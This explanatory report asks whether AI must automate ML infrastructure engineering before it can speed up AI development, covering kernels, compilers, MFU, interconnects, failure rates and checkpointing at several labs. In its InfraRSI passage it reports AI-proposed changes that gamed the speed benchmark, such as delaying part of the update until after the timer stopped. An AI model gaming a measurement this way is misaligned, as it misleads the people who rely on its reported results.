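# Must AI automate ML infrastructure engineering before it can speed up AI development?

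## What is ML infrastructure engineering, and what would automating it mean?

Machine learning (ML) infrastructure engineering is the work of building and maintaining software for training and running AI models efficiently on large numbers of chips. These chips, called accelerators, are built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA, though Google uses its own tensor processing units (TPUs). A large training run uses thousands of them for weeks. Infrastructure engineers write the low-level code that the chips execute, maintain the compilers that turn a researcher's Python into that code, manage how data moves between chips, and restart the run when hardware fails.

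*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, found that the leading AI companies already use their own best models to develop better ones. People disagree about how far this can go. Infrastructure is one possible bottleneck, because every experiment and every new model runs on it. This raises the question of whether AI has to take over infrastructure work before it can greatly speed up AI development.

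Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *How to Scale Your Model*, a textbook from Google DeepMind, that a few years earlier most researchers didn't need to understand this work. Now even "small" models run so close to the limits of the hardware that new research requires thinking about efficiency. They add that promising model designs routinely fail because they run badly at scale or because nobody puts in the work to make them run well. They also recognize that the need for such work can shrink. Alex Krizhevsky had to hand-write GPU code for an early image-recognition network, but within a couple of years libraries had made that unnecessary.

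### From a line of Python to the network

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in matrices. In each training step, the cluster runs a forward pass, which predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a batch of text. It then runs a backward pass, which computes gradients showing how each parameter should change to improve the predictions, and updates the parameters accordingly. The researcher describes these computations in Python, using a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and a whole layer of the model may take only a few lines. Those lines leave nearly everything that determines how long the step takes unspecified.

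Compilers turn the researcher's model code into code for the chip. PyTorch's *torch.compiler* (2023) documents three parts of torch.compile, the function that speeds up PyTorch programs: TorchDynamo captures the model's operations as a graph, AOT Autograd adds the backward pass ahead of time, and TorchInductor generates code for the target chip. JAX programs use a different compiler, XLA, which expresses the model in a set of about a hundred standard operations and then rewrites the program several times. OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview* describes these rewrites. One splits the matrices across devices, following the researcher's annotations, and inserts the data exchanges that the split requires. Another chooses the order in which each matrix is stored in memory. The overview calls fusion, which merges several operations into one kernel, the most important.

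A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. An example from OpenXLA multiplies two matrices, scales the result by 0.125 and flips its sign. If each step ran as a separate kernel, the program would write an intermediate result to the chip's main memory and read it back twice. A fused kernel, which combines all three steps, keeps those results in small, fast storage beside the arithmetic units and writes only the answer to main memory.

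Both compilers generate much of their GPU code using Triton, a Python-based language and compiler for kernels. A PyTorch walkthrough traces the compilation of a kernel that only adds two vectors. Triton turns the Python into a machine-independent form, then one that fixes how the GPU's cores share the data, then the format of LLVM (a general-purpose compiler toolkit), then NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, and finally a binary.

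Software took over part of the kernel engineer's job some time ago, without any AI. When OpenAI released its version of Triton, it listed what a programmer had to manage by hand in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system: combining memory reads into large transfers, staging data in on-chip memory, and scheduling work within and across the GPU's processor blocks. Even people with many years of experience found this hard. Triton handles all of it except the scheduling across blocks, and a matrix multiplication written in Triton reached peak performance with about 25 lines of code. The programmer still chooses how to cut the matrices into tiles.

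New chips bring back some of the manual work. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which can directly multiply numbers in a format where each group of 32 eight-bit values shares one scale factor. The earlier Hopper chips, such as the widely used H100, do eight-bit arithmetic but have no instruction for that format, and the data-center and RTX versions of Blackwell need different instructions for it. Training in this format also requires changing how the software rounds its inputs, stores intermediate values and moves data between chips.

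Those shipments travel over the interconnect, the links that carry data between accelerators. A common way to divide a batch is to give each chip, or group of chips, its own copy of the model and a slice of the text. The copies then have to sum their gradients before the update. An exchange like this among many accelerators at once is called a collective operation. Links within a server or rack are fast. NVIDIA lists 900 gigabytes per second for an H100, and its newer GB200 racks connect 72 GPUs at 1.8 terabytes per second each. Beyond the rack, data crosses a slower network, and a job's speed depends heavily on which machines it gets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that assigning machines at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make a job two to three times slower.

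Some model designs make the traffic much heavier. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many specialized sub-networks, and each mixture-of-experts layer needs one collective operation to dispatch the tokens and another to gather the results. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* puts the total at roughly 120 of these operations per token when DeepSeek R1 generates text.

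### The roofline

A chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, both listed on its data sheet, limit how fast any kernel can run on it. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, and it can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second (3.35 TB/s) between its main memory and its arithmetic units. (The data sheet lists double the first figure, which holds only for matrices with a special pattern of zeros.) Even if the chip computes and loads data at the same time, a kernel takes at least as long as the slower of the two. A kernel has to do about 295 operations (989 / 3.35) for every byte it moves before arithmetic becomes the limit. Below that ratio, its top speed is its own operations per byte times the memory bandwidth, and some of the arithmetic units sit idle. On a graph of speed against operations per byte, the upper limit slopes upward and then goes flat,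 which is why engineers call it the roofline.

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How to Scale Your Model*, works through two cases. The dot product of two vectors of length N, in 16-bit numbers, reads 4N bytes and does about 2N operations, or half an operation per byte, whatever the length of the vectors. On an H100, memory would limit such a kernel to about 1.7 TFLOP/s, under 0.2% of the rated speed, however well it was written. Multiplying a batch of B tokens by a D × F matrix of parameters takes 2BDF operations and moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes. When B is small compared with D and F, the ratio of operations to bytes is roughly B. A GPU therefore needs a batch of about 300 tokens for each copy of the parameters to keep memory from limiting its speed.

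Training usually meets that threshold easily, but generating text often doesn't, because the model produces each user's answer one token at a time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a standard remedy in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. This raised generation speed by a factor of 1.9 to 3.0.

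The same reasoning applies to the network. Suppose two chips split a matrix multiplication along its inner dimension D, each doing half the arithmetic and then sending its partial sums to the other. The textbook's TPU performs 197 TFLOP/s and has a link of 45 gigabytes per second, so the arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if D exceeds about 8,755. This threshold doesn't depend on the batch size, so a bigger batch, which can fix the memory problem, doesn't help here.

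### Model FLOPs utilization

The roofline applies to one operation at a time. For a whole training run, engineers use model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into the computation the model requires:

MFU = 6 × parameters × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip)

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four.

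Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes 6 × 70 billion = 420 billion operations per token. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each rated at 989 TFLOP/s, has a peak of 989,000 trillion operations per second. At 40% MFU, it processes about 942,000 tokens per second and would finish a training run of 15 trillion tokens in about 184 days. At 20%, the run would take a little over a year, with the same chips and the same daily electricity bill. Halving MFU slows training as much as losing half the cluster. *All About Rooflines* reports that H100s and Blackwell B200s usually reach only 80–85% of their rated peak, so a run at 40% could speed up by only about a factor of two unless it switches to a lower-precision number format.

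The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, the step that relates each token to others in the text. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a fuller version from Google's PaLM model, which adds 12 × layers × model width × sequence length operations per token. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, this adds about 15% to the 420 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, engineers count only the parameters that are active for a given token.

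MFU can be low on a cluster that looks busy. A GPU's utilization counter may stay high while the chip is mostly moving data, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out. MFU also depends on model size. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models trained on four H100s, reports 12.4% for a model of 160 million parameters and about 51% for models of 1.5 and 3.2 billion. The smallest model needs so little arithmetic per step that fixed overhead, such as starting kernels and synchronizing chips, takes up most of the time. For very large models, communication and idle time between stages lower MFU again, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests aiming for more than 40%.

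Recent large runs can fall well short of that. Reflection reports 21% for Beam in steady running and 18% averaged over pretraining, the main phase of training. These low figures reflect Beam's design rather than bad engineering. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them per token, so it does less arithmetic relative to the data it has to move. Comparisons between reports can also mislead, because the peak rate depends on the number format. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 TFLOP/s per H100 for training DeepSeek-V3 with eight-bit arithmetic, which is 37% of the chip's 16-bit peak and 19% of its eight-bit peak.

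### Helping an engineer, doing a task, doing the job

Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, and they deliberately don't distinguish sharply between helping people and replacing them. That definition is too broad for asking whether AI must automate ML infrastructure engineering first, which requires separate names for at least three levels of automation.

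When AI assists an engineer, the engineer still does the work, but faster. Toner and colleagues quote an example from the AI company Anthropic, whose security engineers give error traces and documentation to its coding tool, Claude Code, during incidents. Problems that used to take 10 to 15 minutes of reading now take about a third as long.

Automating a task goes further, with a person setting the goal and the rules and AI doing the rest. *InfraRSI* (2026) presents a system that tunes training runs this way. The user fixes the model, the data, the permitted number formats and how far the training loss may drift. The system then proposes settings and code changes, tries them on the hardware, and re-tests the best against the original. On four training workloads using 8 to 16 GPUs, it raised average MFU from 17.4% to 30.0%.

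The checking mattered a great deal. Of 1,212 stored runs, 400 failed the automatic checks, most of them because they crashed or never finished. A few proposals were reward hacking, meaning they scored well by exploiting the measurement. One kind delayed part of the update until after the timer stopped. The language models' forecasts of which changes would help correlated negatively with the measured results. The system still did well because speed is easy to measure and the result is hard to dispute, at least once someone has closed the loopholes.

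Much of a team's job has no such measurement. Somebody has to decide which slowdown to work on, keep the code usable for the next project, and take charge when a run on ten thousand chips stops for no obvious reason. Some of the work can't be separated from research. At Reflection, the available kernels influenced the dimensions of Beam's attention layers, and the rack layout influenced how the engineers divided the model among chips. Automating the whole job would mean that AI handles all of this, including choosing what to do next, and that the company could run without the team.

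Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets the threshold for automating AI development as a whole at AI systems that could substitute for any remote research and development worker at the leading companies. By definition, such systems could do infrastructure engineers' work, apart from hands-on work in the data center. If "acceleration" means only what happens after that point, automating infrastructure engineering is trivially a precondition. The more interesting question is how much AI can speed up development before that point.

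### Three things "precondition" can mean

The question can be read in three ways. One reading is (a) that AI cannot speed up AI development at all until it has automated infrastructure engineering. A weaker reading is (b) that AI speeds up development anyway, but the work left to humans slows or caps the speed-up. Reading (c) concerns growth in computing power, and holds that companies could not keep training larger models on more chips without this automation. These readings are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

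One good example of a company that develops AI markedly faster with AI's help, while people still run its infrastructure, would disprove the claim that such acceleration is impossible. The relevant measure is the company's uplift, the factor by which AI raises its overall output, because an engineer who writes code twice as fast may only spend longer waiting for the cluster. Evidence that AI is bad at writing kernels would do little to support the claim, since AI might still speed up everything else.

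Whether human work would slow or cap the acceleration depends on how much of AI development is infrastructure work and how far more of other inputs can make up for a shortage of it. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process left unimproved limits the gain from improving the rest. Toner and colleagues mention operating data centers as one activity that might hold progress back in this way, but they also put performance optimization and cluster management on the lowest rung of their ladder of AI research tasks, among those that look easiest to automate. Their workshop participants disagreed about bottlenecks in general, and often drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence about whether an obstacle would last or soon be overcome.

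Testing the scaling claim requires evidence about clusters and the people who run them, not benchmarks of AI coding. In *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) argue that moving data has become the dominant bottleneck for large models, and that AI changes over months while hardware takes years. This suggests that infrastructure engineers will have more work, but it doesn't show that they will be unable to keep up. The paper is also a call for more research on the problem, so it is likely to stress the difficulty. Reflection ran reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across about 10,500 GPUs without an AI that could replace its infrastructure team. Training can also keep scaling as efficiency falls, as long as a company can buy chips faster than its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) declines. Scaling would stop only if added chips yielded almost no extra training or large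 runs broke down too often to finish.

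## Which teams and software systems would the automation have to cover?

To replace its infrastructure engineers, an AI company would need AI that can do about ten kinds of work. Companies divide this work differently, and one engineer often works in several areas. The test times in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates for a typical change.

| Area | What the engineers do | Systems they maintain | How quickly and cheaply they can test a change | What a mistake costs |
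|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels and performance | Write and tune kernels for each type of chip | Triton and CUDA kernels; matrix libraries such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS | Seconds to minutes on one chip | Wrong numbers or a slow training step; little if a test catches it |
| Compilers and numerics | Improve the code that compilers generate; choose number formats | torch.compile, XLA, Triton | Minutes for speed; days of training to see whether rounding hurts the model | A slightly worse model, with no obvious cause |
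| Training frameworks and parallelism | Divide the model and its data among chips | Megatron-LM, PyTorch's distributed training code | Minutes on a few machines for speed; weeks for faults that build up slowly | Wasted chip time or an unstable run |
| Networking and collective operations | Keep data moving between chips and around failed links | NCCL and similar libraries, network protocols, switch settings | Minutes on a few machines; some faults need tens of thousands of real or simulated GPUs | The whole job stalls |
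| Cluster scheduling and hardware health | Assign machines to jobs; find and remove faulty ones | Job schedulers, health checks, monitoring | Days or weeks of watching a whole cluster | Idle machines, or a faulty chip that keeps returning to the job |
| Storage and data pipelines | Prepare and load training data; save the state of the run | Shared file systems, data loaders, checkpoints | Minutes for correctness; a full-size job for behavior under load | Lost progress or training on damaged data |
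| Reinforcement learning systems | Coordinate generation, grading and training | Generation servers, graders, trainers | Hours to days on many chips | Idle chips, or a model that learns from wrong grades |
| Inference serving | Answer users' requests quickly and cheaply | Request schedulers, caches, generation code | Minutes with recorded requests, then a trial on a few users | Slow or wrong answers until engineers undo the change |
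| Experiment tooling | Help researchers launch, track and compare experiments | Launch scripts, logs, evaluation code | Minutes | Wrong conclusions about which ideas work |
| Physical data-center work | Install, cable, test and repair machines | Racks, optics, power, cooling | Minutes to hours per machine, plus any wait for parts | Damaged hardware or disturbed links nearby |

### From one chip to the whole cluster

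The areas differ most in the resources needed to test a change, and kernels need the fewest. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a dataset for training AI models to write kernels for AMD's GPUs, checks whether a kernel compiles, whether its results match a PyTorch reference, and how much faster it runs than the code it replaces. An engineer can run all three checks on one chip and lose almost nothing if the kernel fails. Most kernels in the dataset are also self-contained, and only about 8% of its Triton samples span several files that depend on each other. That share is probably higher in real code, because self-contained kernels are easier to collect.

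A change to how the chips round numbers can pass all three checks and still harm the model, because small errors can build up over weeks of training. The surest test is to train the same model both ways and compare the results. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this when it began training on AMD's chips as well as NVIDIA's. Across tens of models, the training losses on the two kinds of chip agreed to within 0.3%.

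Faults in the training framework can take even longer to appear. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) gives an example from Apertus, a Swiss language model. Megatron-LM, the open-source framework that divided the model among chips, was computing some of the gradients late. The gradients grew in the later stages of training and made large-scale pretraining unstable. The team had to fix this before training could scale reliably to 4,096 GPUs. A short test on a few chips would probably have missed the fault.

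Other faults depend on the number of machines. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes NCCLX, the library Meta built to handle communication between GPUs for its Llama 4 models. The same code that worked on a smaller cluster failed beyond about 64,000 GPUs, where a queue in the operating system overflowed and silently dropped connections while the job was starting.

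Engineers don't always need the full cluster to find such faults. Meta replaced the GPU and network libraries with dummy versions and ran 32 copies of the program on each of 3,072 ordinary servers, which let it rehearse the startup of a 96,000-GPU job without any GPUs. The rehearsals also revealed steps where the amount of work grew with the square of the number of GPUs. Startup at that scale took over four minutes with NVIDIA's standard library, NCCL, and was up to 11 times faster with NCCLX. The method works well for startup and connection problems, but it can't reproduce an overheating chip or a calculation that goes wrong only on real hardware.

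### How OpenAI trained GPT-4.5

A run larger than any the company has tried before combines most of these problems. OpenAI staff described one such run, the pretraining of GPT-4.5, in a 2025 video. According to Deciphr AI's notes on the video, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the project began about two years before the discussion, and preparation started a year before the training run. The designers of the model and of the computing system worked closely together for the six to nine months before launch.

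OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single one had enough computing power. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotes from the video, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says the team couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on the same software as GPT-4. OpenAI launched the run with unresolved problems, as it almost always does. The new hardware failed often at first and much less later. Engineers kept fixing and speeding up the system during the run, and the estimated time to completion fell from about two years to "something tangible."

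One bug that was hard to diagnose crashed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 training run about once every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough that a less careful team might have ignored it. Several other open bugs had seemingly unrelated symptoms. The team voted on the most likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct one, a simple summation in PyTorch, which Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies as the function torch.sum. An engineer found the bug by reading the code and noticing that OpenAI's run used a path that most people probably never hit. Fixing it stopped the crashes and removed the other symptoms too.

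This part of the search took no GPU time because it only involved reading code, but confirming the fix required running the cluster. If a bug causes a crash once in a thousand steps on average, a run that still has the bug has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 steps without crashing (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The engineers would therefore need thousands of clean steps, each using the whole cluster, to be reasonably sure the fix had worked. In this case the run was already under way, so they didn't need a separate one to test the fix, but a wrong guess would have meant more crashes.

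Much of the remaining work required judgment. The staff watched noisy measurements for signs of trouble, and one estimated that about half of the things that looked really bad turned out to be fine. Continuing a broken run wastes more time than stopping a healthy one. An AI system that took over this job would need to make the same judgments, with few past runs of that size to learn from.

One speaker recalled that a flagship model had taken hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, although accounts of the conversation differ on whether the model was GPT-4 or GPT-4.5. According to Deciphr AI, experience and better systems have made retraining a model like GPT-4 more manageable. This suggests that infrastructure work is hardest when a company moves to a new scale and becomes much easier when repeated.

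### Moving Meta's training to AMD chips

Changing the chips can require as much engineering as adding more of them. Meta trains the recommendation models behind its feeds and ads on NVIDIA's B200 and AMD's MI350X, which have nearly the same rated speed. AMD's tools translate most NVIDIA code automatically, so the programs mostly ran on the new chips with little manual work, but often slowly. Zhang and colleagues describe changes in nearly every layer:

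- *Matrix multiplication.* A GPU divides a large matrix into tiles and shares them among its processor units. With 20 tiles and 8 units, the job takes three rounds, and four units sit idle in the last one, so the chip does at most 20/24, or 83%, of the work it could. A different tile size may fit better, but each recommendation model uses thousands of matrix shapes, too many to tune one by one. The engineers wrote a mathematical model that chooses the tiles in microseconds and gets 93% of the performance that exhaustive testing would achieve.
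- *Collective operations.* AMD's library was at first half as fast as NVIDIA's. One of its protocols wrote 128 bytes at a time, while AMD's cache handles 64. A version that fit the cache doubled the speed of two common operations, and with other fixes the library came within 10–15% of NVIDIA's.
- *Kernels.* The MI350X consists of eight smaller dies. When thousands of threads add to one shared counter, the dies have to coordinate, and such a kernel can run more than ten times slower than on a B200. The engineers made each block of threads add up its own total first and update the shared counter once. This cut about a million updates to about a thousand and made one kernel over four times faster.
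- *The PyTorch compiler.* Many of its rules for generating code came from years of tuning on NVIDIA's chips. Even after the changes, its kernels for transformers (the design behind most language models) ran about 30% slower than on the B200.
- *Model settings.* The MI350X has 288 gigabytes of memory and the B200 has 180. Meta used the extra space for larger batches and for storing intermediate results that it would otherwise have to recompute. Together with moving some data from the host machine into GPU memory, this made one model 26% faster.
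- *Power.* Letting the chips briefly exceed their steady power limit added 3–6% to training speed.

One model ended up 1.5 times faster than its direct translation. Across ten production models, the AMD chips averaged 101% of the B200's training speed, with equal numbers of chips and equal batches. Meta runs its B200s at a reduced power limit, so this result isn't a general ranking of the two chips.

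The paper has 58 authors, 46 from Meta and 12 from AMD. The list may include managers and leave out people who did part of the work, but it suggests that the move needed dozens of people with specialties ranging from linear algebra to power management. AI agents did some of the porting and kernel tuning, using rules that human specialists had worked out and written down.

A company that trains only language models may need less kernel work than Meta, because recommendation models use far more varied operations. Meta's experience is also weak evidence about the largest training runs. About 99% of its recommendation jobs use 128 GPUs or fewer, although it has trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs.

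### Keeping a run alive

Once a run has started, the work shifts from making it fast to keeping it going. At OpenAI, a team called Workload Systems makes sure training uses the GPUs efficiently and restarts quickly after failures. Greg Steinbrecher, an engineer on the team, described the job on OpenAI's podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026). Team members sit beside the researchers, talk with them every day about how their work fits the machines, and are on call at night during big runs.

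Working so closely makes sense because broken hardware and buggy research code can look alike. Si and colleagues describe a job on 8,000 GPUs that kept restarting, with error logs that didn't show why. Engineers traced which collective operation had stalled first and found a faulty network card. In another case, a developer saw only a generic timeout. The same kind of tracing showed that one GPU had never joined an exchange that all the others were waiting in, and the cause was a bug in the developer's code. Finding a bad machine by hand can take hours or days, so Meta built a program that does the tracing automatically.

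Some faulty chips produce wrong numbers without crashing. Meta's software looks for them by repeating a training step and comparing the results. If the results differ, the GPUs in a machine check one another, and the software removes the machine if one GPU's result differs from all the others. Meta also runs this check on machines before they join the cluster. At that stage, it catches more than twice as much corruption as AMD's own tool.

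None of this tracing and voting needs a language model, and better system design can remove some jobs. After the GPT-4.5 run, Tootoonchian wanted the network to handle its own faults so that the rest of the system wouldn't have to. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), which he coauthored, describes a protocol that does much of this. The protocol spreads the packets of each transfer over more than a hundred paths. When a packet goes missing, the protocol resends it and stops using the path that lost it. Software tests that path in the background and puts it back into use if it recovers.

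This lets "very small teams", in the paper's words, run the networks of several supercomputers, each with thousands of switches. When a switch higher up in the network malfunctions, they can reboot it without coordinating the reboot with running jobs. Team size is therefore a poor measure of how hard a job would be to automate, because a small team may be looking after a system that already automates the routine work and leaves mainly the unusual cases to people.

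Scheduling can involve a trade-off between the scale of a job and the quality of the model. Slides on sam.onl (2026) describe this conflict at Aurora, a US supercomputer. One of its main research programs expects jobs to use at least 20% of the machine, or about 2,000 nodes. Spreading a model over that many nodes requires very large batches, which can make training unstable and produce a worse model. An engineer who considered only how busy the machine was would miss this problem. The slides also list three levels of recovery: restarting the job, replacing a node and restarting a single process.

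Recovery from a crash depends on storage, because a restarted run continues from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of training. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a crash but can slow the run. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) covers checkpoints, data preparation and the problem of loading Python from a shared file system at scale. Thousands of machines reading the same small files at once can delay the start of training.

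### Reinforcement learning, serving and experiments

Reinforcement learning combines training and generation in one system. Servers generate many attempts at a task, graders score them, and a trainer updates the model and sends the new parameters back to the servers. The servers are idle part of the time if they wait for every update, but if they continue with older parameters, the model learns from attempts that its current version might not have made, which can weaken training. Deciding how old the parameters may be is therefore both an engineering and a research decision, and testing it requires training long enough to see whether the model still improves.

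The graders are another source of error. For programming tasks, they have to run the model's code safely, often in thousands of separate environments. If an environment breaks and marks correct answers as wrong, the model learns to avoid those answers. Speed measurements wouldn't reveal this, because the chips stay busy and the system keeps producing scores.

Serving a model to users shares much of its software with training but has different bottlenecks. In a mixture-of-experts model, GPUs exchange many small messages. Si and colleagues estimate the time for one exchange as

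T = c × (N − 1) + S ÷ B

where N is the number of participants, c is the time it takes to prepare a message, S is the amount of data for each participant and B is the bandwidth. When S is small, preparing the messages takes most of the time, so a faster network barely helps and more participants make the exchange slower. In Meta's measurements, preparation took about 70% of the time. A redesigned exchange cut the time per generation step by roughly 15–80% in tests on 4 to 16 servers. Engineers can usually try such a change on recorded requests first and undo it quickly if users have problems, which makes serving easier to automate than a single long training run.

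Experiment tooling looks like ordinary software development, and engineers can test most of it within minutes. Mistakes can still do a lot of damage by misleading researchers. If test data leaked into the training data, for example, a change that only helped the model memorize could look like an improvement, and researchers might build months of work on it. OpenAI's staff said in the GPT-4.5 discussion that they measure progress partly on the company's internal code, which they know isn't on the internet.

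### Work outside the AI companies

AI companies don't control all of the software they depend on. Chip makers write the drivers, firmware and much of the code for matrix multiplication and collective operations. The bug in the GPT-4.5 run was in PyTorch, an open-source project with contributors at many companies. The Apertus team traced its unstable training to Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA develops. Meta contributed its improvements for AMD's chips to PyTorch, Triton and ROCm, AMD's software platform.

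Networking involves even more companies. The paper on OpenAI's network protocol has 50 authors, ten each from OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and NVIDIA. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) also lists Intel as a partner. The protocol had to work in network cards from three manufacturers, so OpenAI couldn't have deployed it by changing only its own code.

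Companies that run clusters for others also do some of this work. One of them, Infrawaves, worked with the AI company Zhipu and several other Chinese companies and universities on *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025). The paper presents a replacement for NCCL. In production clusters, the replacement raised training speed by up to 5.28% and avoided some of the restarts that follow a failed link.

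Automating the infrastructure team at one AI company would leave all these outside teams in place. For open-source software, that may not matter much, since the company could use its AI to repair its own copy without waiting for anyone. Closed firmware and new hardware features are harder, because the company can't change them without the manufacturer. Manufacturers can also use AI to write code faster, but the companies would still have to agree on how their products work together.

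### Work that needs hands

Someone also has to install the machines, lay the cables, test new hardware under load and replace failed parts. Engineers can check and update most firmware remotely, but a technician may have to visit a machine that no longer responds. Steinbrecher said on OpenAI's podcast that a single building contains millions of optical links. When a link between a machine and its nearest switch fails and stays down, OpenAI takes the machine out of use and reports it for repair.

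Araujo and colleagues report that a technician who repairs one link can disturb its neighbors and make them drop out briefly. OpenAI used to take an unreliable link out of service until someone had repaired and tested it. The new protocol avoids a link whenever it stops working, so OpenAI can now leave an unreliable link in service during the repair and give the repair a lower priority. A technician still has to do the repair, but delays do much less harm.

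Electrical power is another physical limit. OpenAI has to start its large training jobs slowly to avoid destabilizing the power grid, even if the software could launch them faster.

A fully automated software team would still depend on people for all of this, at least until robots could do it. That may slow down building new clusters, because every additional machine needs space, power and cables. It should matter less for research on an existing cluster, where the number of repairs depends mainly on how many machines there are and how heavily they are used, rather than on how quickly an AI system comes up with better experiments.

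## Would scaling stall without this work, and how much computing power does it add?

Human engineers have so far solved infrastructure problems well enough for training runs to keep growing. Larger clusters have more machines that can break, and in most large training runs a single broken GPU stops all the others. Larger clusters also spend more time moving data, and each new kind of chip needs new code. Runs on 100,000 GPUs would go badly if nobody worked on these problems, which are the main reasons to think that companies couldn't keep training larger models unless AI took over infrastructure engineering.

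### How often a large run breaks down

Meta published unusually detailed records of training Llama 3, its leading model of 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs, or once every 3.1 hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the stops. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes.

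The best interval between checkpoints balances the time spent saving against the work repeated after a stop. Suppose a checkpoint takes time C to save, the engineers save one every T, and failures come every μ on average. Saving uses a share C/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the run repeats T/2 of work for every μ. The share of time lost is

W = C/T + T/(2μ)

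The loss is smallest when T = √(2Cμ), where it equals √(2C/μ). Engineers call this expression for T Young's formula, after a 1974 paper. *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (Cappello, Casanova and Robert, 2009) derives it this way.

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, a run with Llama 3's failure rate should save one every 19 minutes and would lose about 10% of its time. A run on 100,000 GPUs should save one every 8 minutes and would lose about 26%.

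These figures leave out the time needed to restart the job, which Cappello and colleagues add as the restart time divided by μ. Ten-minute restarts would add 5 percentage points to the loss on 16,384 GPUs and 33 points on 100,000, bringing the larger cluster's total to 59%. That total is rough, because the formula is accurate only when saving and restarting take little time compared with the gap between failures (*Optimal Checkpointing Period*, 2013). But the formula still shows why restarts become the bigger problem as clusters grow, since using four times as many chips doubles the checkpoint loss and quadruples the restart loss.

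The assumption of a fixed failure rate per chip is also rough. *TrainMover* (2024) cites 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs at Meta. At that rate, a job the size of Llama 3's would have failed every half hour, about six times as often as it did. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Meta, gives more recent data. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, down from about 3.8 for Llama 3. But at 100,000 GPUs Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes, or 6.4 a day per 1,000 servers. The higher rate could be partly because new hardware often fails more at first, as it did in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run, or because a larger cluster has more network equipment that can break.

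### How engineers reduce the losses

The Llama 3 run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, partly because Meta had cut the time spent on checkpoints and startup. ByteDance has gone further with a system that saves a checkpoint at every training step and slows training by less than 0.9%, as described in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The system backs up each checkpoint on other machines in the cluster, chosen so that one fault is unlikely to destroy both copies. After a failure, the run repeats very little work and doesn't have to fetch terabytes of data from remote storage.

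ByteDance also keeps spare machines that have already passed their checks, so a restart doesn't have to wait for the scheduler to find new ones. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, this made recovery up to 10.9 times faster. When the system can't identify which machine is at fault, it removes the whole group of suspected machines, because leaving thousands of GPUs idle during an investigation would waste more computing time. One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time training.

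Google designs its clusters with spares. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), the latest cluster has 9,216 chips in 144 blocks of 64. Four jobs of 2,048 chips need 128 blocks, which leaves 16 spare. Switches use tiny movable mirrors to redirect the light in the optical cables, so a spare block can replace a broken one anywhere in the machine without anyone moving a cable.

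Meta found that faster restarts were no longer enough beyond about 32,000 GPUs. Connecting all the GPUs to each other took 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds at 98,000, even with Meta's improved communication library. The first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. A full restart took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart left 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

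The solution was to restart only part of the job. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,304 H100s into 12 groups of 8,192, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. When a GPU fails, the other 11 groups leave its group out of the gradient sum and continue. The failed group replaces the faulty machine, restarts, and copies the current state of the model from a working group while the others compute their next step. It adds a gradient of zero to that step's sum, so it ends the step with the same model as the rest.

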